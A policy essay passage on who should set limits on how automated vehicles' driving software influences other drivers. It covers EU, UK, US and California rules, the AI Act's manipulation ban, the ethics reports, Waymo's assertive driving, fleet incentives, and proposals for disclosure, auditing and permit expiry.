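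The draft regulation's clause on unreasonable disruption of traffic comes closer than most rules to addressing influence on other drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal for interpreting it. Under that proposal, the clause would allow normal interactions that make other people adjust their speed, such as joining from a slip road or slowing for traffic lights. Blocking a lane to make room for a platoon is much harder to describe as normal than a necessary merge, but the proposal does not settle whether it would be allowed.

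The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require the vehicles to adapt to surrounding traffic, such as by not disrupting its flow, and to signal their manoeuvres. In a dangerous situation, the system must not rank the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside. But the regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a human-driven vehicle. A manufacturer could read this as permission to shift some risk from its passengers to surrounding drivers, as long as the total did not rise. The British draft guards against this better because it addresses each group separately.

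In the United States, authority is more divided. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicle design and safety, while another federal agency regulates the operation of commercial vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). States license drivers and write traffic rules. This division made sense when the vehicle and the driver were separate, but an automated car's merging software is part of the vehicle's design and also controls how it drives.

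Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Later that month, NHTSA asked for comments on an update to its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A parallel set of UN rules covers countries such as the United States, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of it to adopt.

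Congress may also take power from the states. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would set federal safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February, with one of its original sponsors voting against it.

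California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules adopted in April that require manufacturers to present a structured case that their vehicles are safe and to report data that include hard braking. Police can send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, and the state can restrict a fleet's size, speed or location. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond to a notice, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026). Because a notice requires an alleged violation, a manufacturer would not receive one for a car that lawfully makes fifty people brake every morning.

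### Whether the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

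Most driving manoeuvres would not meet this test, since keeping a steady gap or merging honestly doesn't deceive anyone. A feigned merge comes closest, but a regulator would still have to show that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Article 5 may not apply to these cars. Article 2 of the Act, as adopted, exempts high-risk AI from nearly all of the Act's provisions, including Article 5, when the AI is in a product covered by certain older safety laws. Those laws include the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Software that drives a car and needs official approval as a safety component therefore seems to fall outside the ban, and legislators would have to put any equivalent rule into vehicle law.

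The law might treat a program on a server, like the Speed Planner in Nashville, more strictly than a car that follows its speed recommendations. The Act separately classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, and that category does not have the same exemption. This interpretation is based on the Act's wording, and the courts may disagree.

### Two official ethics reports

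Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. It gave the state responsibility for licensing and monitoring automated systems, so it would not have let manufacturers alone set the limits on how vehicles influence other drivers. It also held that protecting individuals comes before all other utilitarian considerations, and that people who create risks by travelling must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

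The commission also called it ethically questionable to fully connect and centrally control all vehicles unless the system could rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles. A server that coordinates a hundred cars is far from that kind of control, but a national network of wave-damping cars would be closer. The commission wanted an independent body to review the principles behind the programming and officials to explain them to the public.

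In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The group considered how risk falls on different people, and recommended using automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities, such as the greater danger to cyclists and pedestrians. It also called for more transparent algorithms and for public participation in decisions about them.

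Both reports support public control and focus much more on injury than on delay. Neither settles how long a car may delay one driver to save fuel for twenty others. The German priority for individuals makes most sense as a limit on danger, because applying it to every second of delay would forbid traffic lights.

### When a company changes its cars' manners

Manufacturers are already making these decisions. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to wait at stop signs and readily let other drivers in. By late 2025, people were describing cars that changed lanes in a tunnel and accelerated as soon as a pedestrian was clear. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because they needed to be to expand in such a busy city.

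Waymo has a reasonable argument. Ludwick says that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and a car that waits indefinitely behind a parked lorry holds up the traffic behind it. The company also reports 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. The anecdotes in the article are a poor measure of how often Waymo's cars inconvenience anyone, and they don't show that the new driving style is more dangerous.

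Still, the company that decided how assertive the cars should be also earns more when they finish trips sooner. Bindley mentions no public body that approved the change or measured its effect on other drivers. Regular software updates can change how a whole fleet drives within weeks, whereas a city would have no obvious way to make human drivers more assertive.

San Francisco's experience also shows how little control a city may have. The city took its concerns about Waymo to Washington after traffic jams on 4 July 2026 and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

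### Fleets with their own aims

A company has less reason to be considerate when most of the people it delays are not its customers. Suppose an assertive merge saves the passenger 4 seconds and costs the drivers behind a total of 6. If a fleet makes up a fraction $f$ of the traffic, its own passengers bear about that fraction of the cost, so the fleet's net gain in seconds is

$$4 - 6f.$$

When the fleet makes up 5 per cent of the traffic, it saves 3.7 seconds per merge, although traffic as a whole loses 2 seconds. The merge stops benefiting the fleet only when the fleet makes up more than two-thirds of the traffic.

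Competition doesn't solve this. Suppose two fleets each have half the traffic, and each gains 1 second from its own assertive merging but loses 3 from its rival's. When both merge assertively, each is 2 seconds worse off than if neither did, but a fleet that stopped alone would lose another second. A rule that stopped both would make both better off, so even a company that dislikes regulation might support it.

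The same reasoning explains why companies may provide too little wave damping. In the earlier example, the 18 drivers closest behind a damping car each saved 7.5 cents of fuel, or $1.35 together. If keeping the gap costs the car's own passenger a net 7.5 cents in lost time, the company gains overall only if more than 5.6 per cent of the drivers behind are its customers. The Nashville fleet made up only 1 to 3 per cent of traffic. A road authority could pay for the damping or require it, since it is responsible for all 18 drivers.

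A fleet could also favour its own passengers directly. One car might slow down to let another car from the same company merge, making the drivers behind wait, or the company might sell faster merges to passengers who pay more. Neither has to break a traffic law. An inspector could check for favouritism by running the same simulated merge twice, once with a car from the fleet trying to merge and once with a car from outside it. If the software makes room only for the fleet's car, someone should have to justify the difference.

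Fleets that behave well alone may also interfere with each other. Suppose one company's cars leave long gaps to save fuel, and another company's cars keep moving into those gaps to save time. Each cut-in will make one of the first company's cars slow down again. Approving each company's software separately would not reveal this problem. The regulator would have to simulate the fleets together and then monitor them on the road.

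### Comparing the candidates

No single body has the knowledge, independence and authority to set every limit.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflict of interest | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Knows its software and logs, but not the whole road | To owners and customers; to other drivers mainly through the courts | Strong: its passengers pay | Wherever it sells or runs cars |
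| Vehicle regulator | Can test software, but needs the manufacturer's data | To government | May want to attract the industry | Wide, where countries accept each other's approvals |
| Road authority | Knows local traffic and who uses the road | To a state or local government that residents can vote out | May value traffic flow over residents' air | Stops at the boundary |
| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | Directly to voters | Lobbying | Stops at the border, except through treaties |
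| Public deliberation | Can find out which delays and risks people accept | None, unless officials must respond | Low, if organisers choose participants fairly | Answers may differ from place to place |

The manufacturer has a conflict of interest, but there is still a case for giving it some control. It can discover dangerous behavior in its software and correct it overnight, while a regulator might take a year to amend a rule. Detailed rules could also lock in a poor design. These are reasons to let the manufacturer choose how to meet a limit and make urgent safety repairs, but not to let it decide how much delay or danger other people must accept.

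Public deliberation is better suited to questions about trade-offs than to technical ones. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places on what "careful and competent" driving should mean. Participants moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous, and they described good driving by how a person behaves rather than by crash statistics. A similar group could sensibly discuss whether 5 seconds of delay is acceptable in exchange for cleaner air, but it could not determine whether a driver model fails once in a thousand merges or once in a million.

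The work is best divided by type of decision. A legislature should decide which kinds of influence to prohibit, such as feigned manoeuvres and blocking outside emergencies, because these are judgements about people's rights. The vehicle regulator should test whether the software follows those rules and stays within limits on risk. The road authority should decide where and when wave damping may operate and how much delay it may cause, after consulting the people who use the road and those who live beside it.

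Wave damping is especially suited to limits set by the road authority because its benefit depends so much on local traffic. The authority could send target speeds to every company's cars, as the Nashville server did for one fleet, and post the same speeds on signs. Cars from competing fleets would then have the same target speeds. The settings might change at a state line, but cars already adjust to speed limits that change there.

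When authority is divided, each body can blame another. If a driver complains about a car blocking a lane, the city may say that the state regulates vehicles, and the state may say that the federal government regulates software. The law should therefore name one body that receives complaints and can order an immediate stop, even if other bodies set the underlying rules. In the United States, a federal law that overrode state rules without creating such a body would leave drivers less protected than Californians are now.

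### What an authority could require

Whoever sets the limits will need information that manufacturers rarely volunteer. For a car with an influence-aware planner, the manufacturer should disclose every term in the objective function and whether the software predicts how other drivers will respond. For a learned controller, it should disclose the rewards used in training, since the finished software may contain no readable objective. The manufacturer should also report any update that changes how the car merges, follows or yields before releasing it to the whole fleet.

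Some of these rules can be public. Zhang and colleagues released the code for the Interstate 24 speed limits along with data from a typical morning, and wave damping works well even when drivers know the rule. But drivers who knew exactly when an automated car would back off during a merge could exploit it. The regulator should see those thresholds, but a general description is enough for everyone else.

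Current recording rules leave out much of what affects surrounding drivers. Under the EU regulation as adopted in 2022, an automated driving system has to store the start and end of a lane change only if they fall within 30 seconds before certain events, such as an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or an abandoned lane change. A completed merge that makes the driver behind brake hard may therefore leave no record. An authority could require the car to record how hard vehicles behind it brake after every merge, or after a random sample of merges if storage is limited. The records would not need to include number plates or faces.

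Auditors should not rely on the manufacturer's measurements alone. On Interstate 24, the signs appeared to warn correctly of very slow traffic 98.0 per cent of the time when researchers checked them against the same kind of radar data that the controllers used, but 88.6 per cent of the time when checked against detailed camera data. A car company that judges its merges with its own sensors could make a similar mistake. The authority should choose the auditor, even if the manufacturer pays, and the auditor should have access to roadside cameras.

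Drivers need a way to complain about an automated vehicle that does not depend on a police officer being there. Bindley describes officers in San Bruno who stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and spoke to an apologetic company representative through the car's speaker. Most drivers will never have that conversation, so they should be able to report a time, place and direction of travel, and the company should have to find the car and explain its manoeuvre. Forty complaints about the same slip road are worth investigating, even though a single complaint proves little.

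Finally, the authority needs the power to suspend a manoeuvre without taking every car off the road. California can already restrict where and how fast a fleet drives. Its local emergency officials can also order automated vehicles out of an area, and companies must direct the vehicles to leave within two minutes. A regulator could similarly suspend lane clearing across a city while still allowing ordinary lane changes. It should agree the triggers for a suspension in advance, such as a set rate of hard braking behind the cars, to avoid disputes after a crash.

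Permits should also expire. At about 42 crashes a month, the rate on the 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24, researchers could detect a 20 per cent change in crashes within a year or two. A 5 per cent change could take more than a decade to detect, by which time both the software and the drivers around it will have changed. A permit that lasts two or three years would require the company to return with new evidence and let the authority tighten the limits without first proving wrongdoing. If the authority refuses to renew a permit for wave damping, the cars should close their long gaps gradually and at a quiet time of day, because a hundred cars speeding up at once in rush hour could start the waves that damping is meant to prevent.
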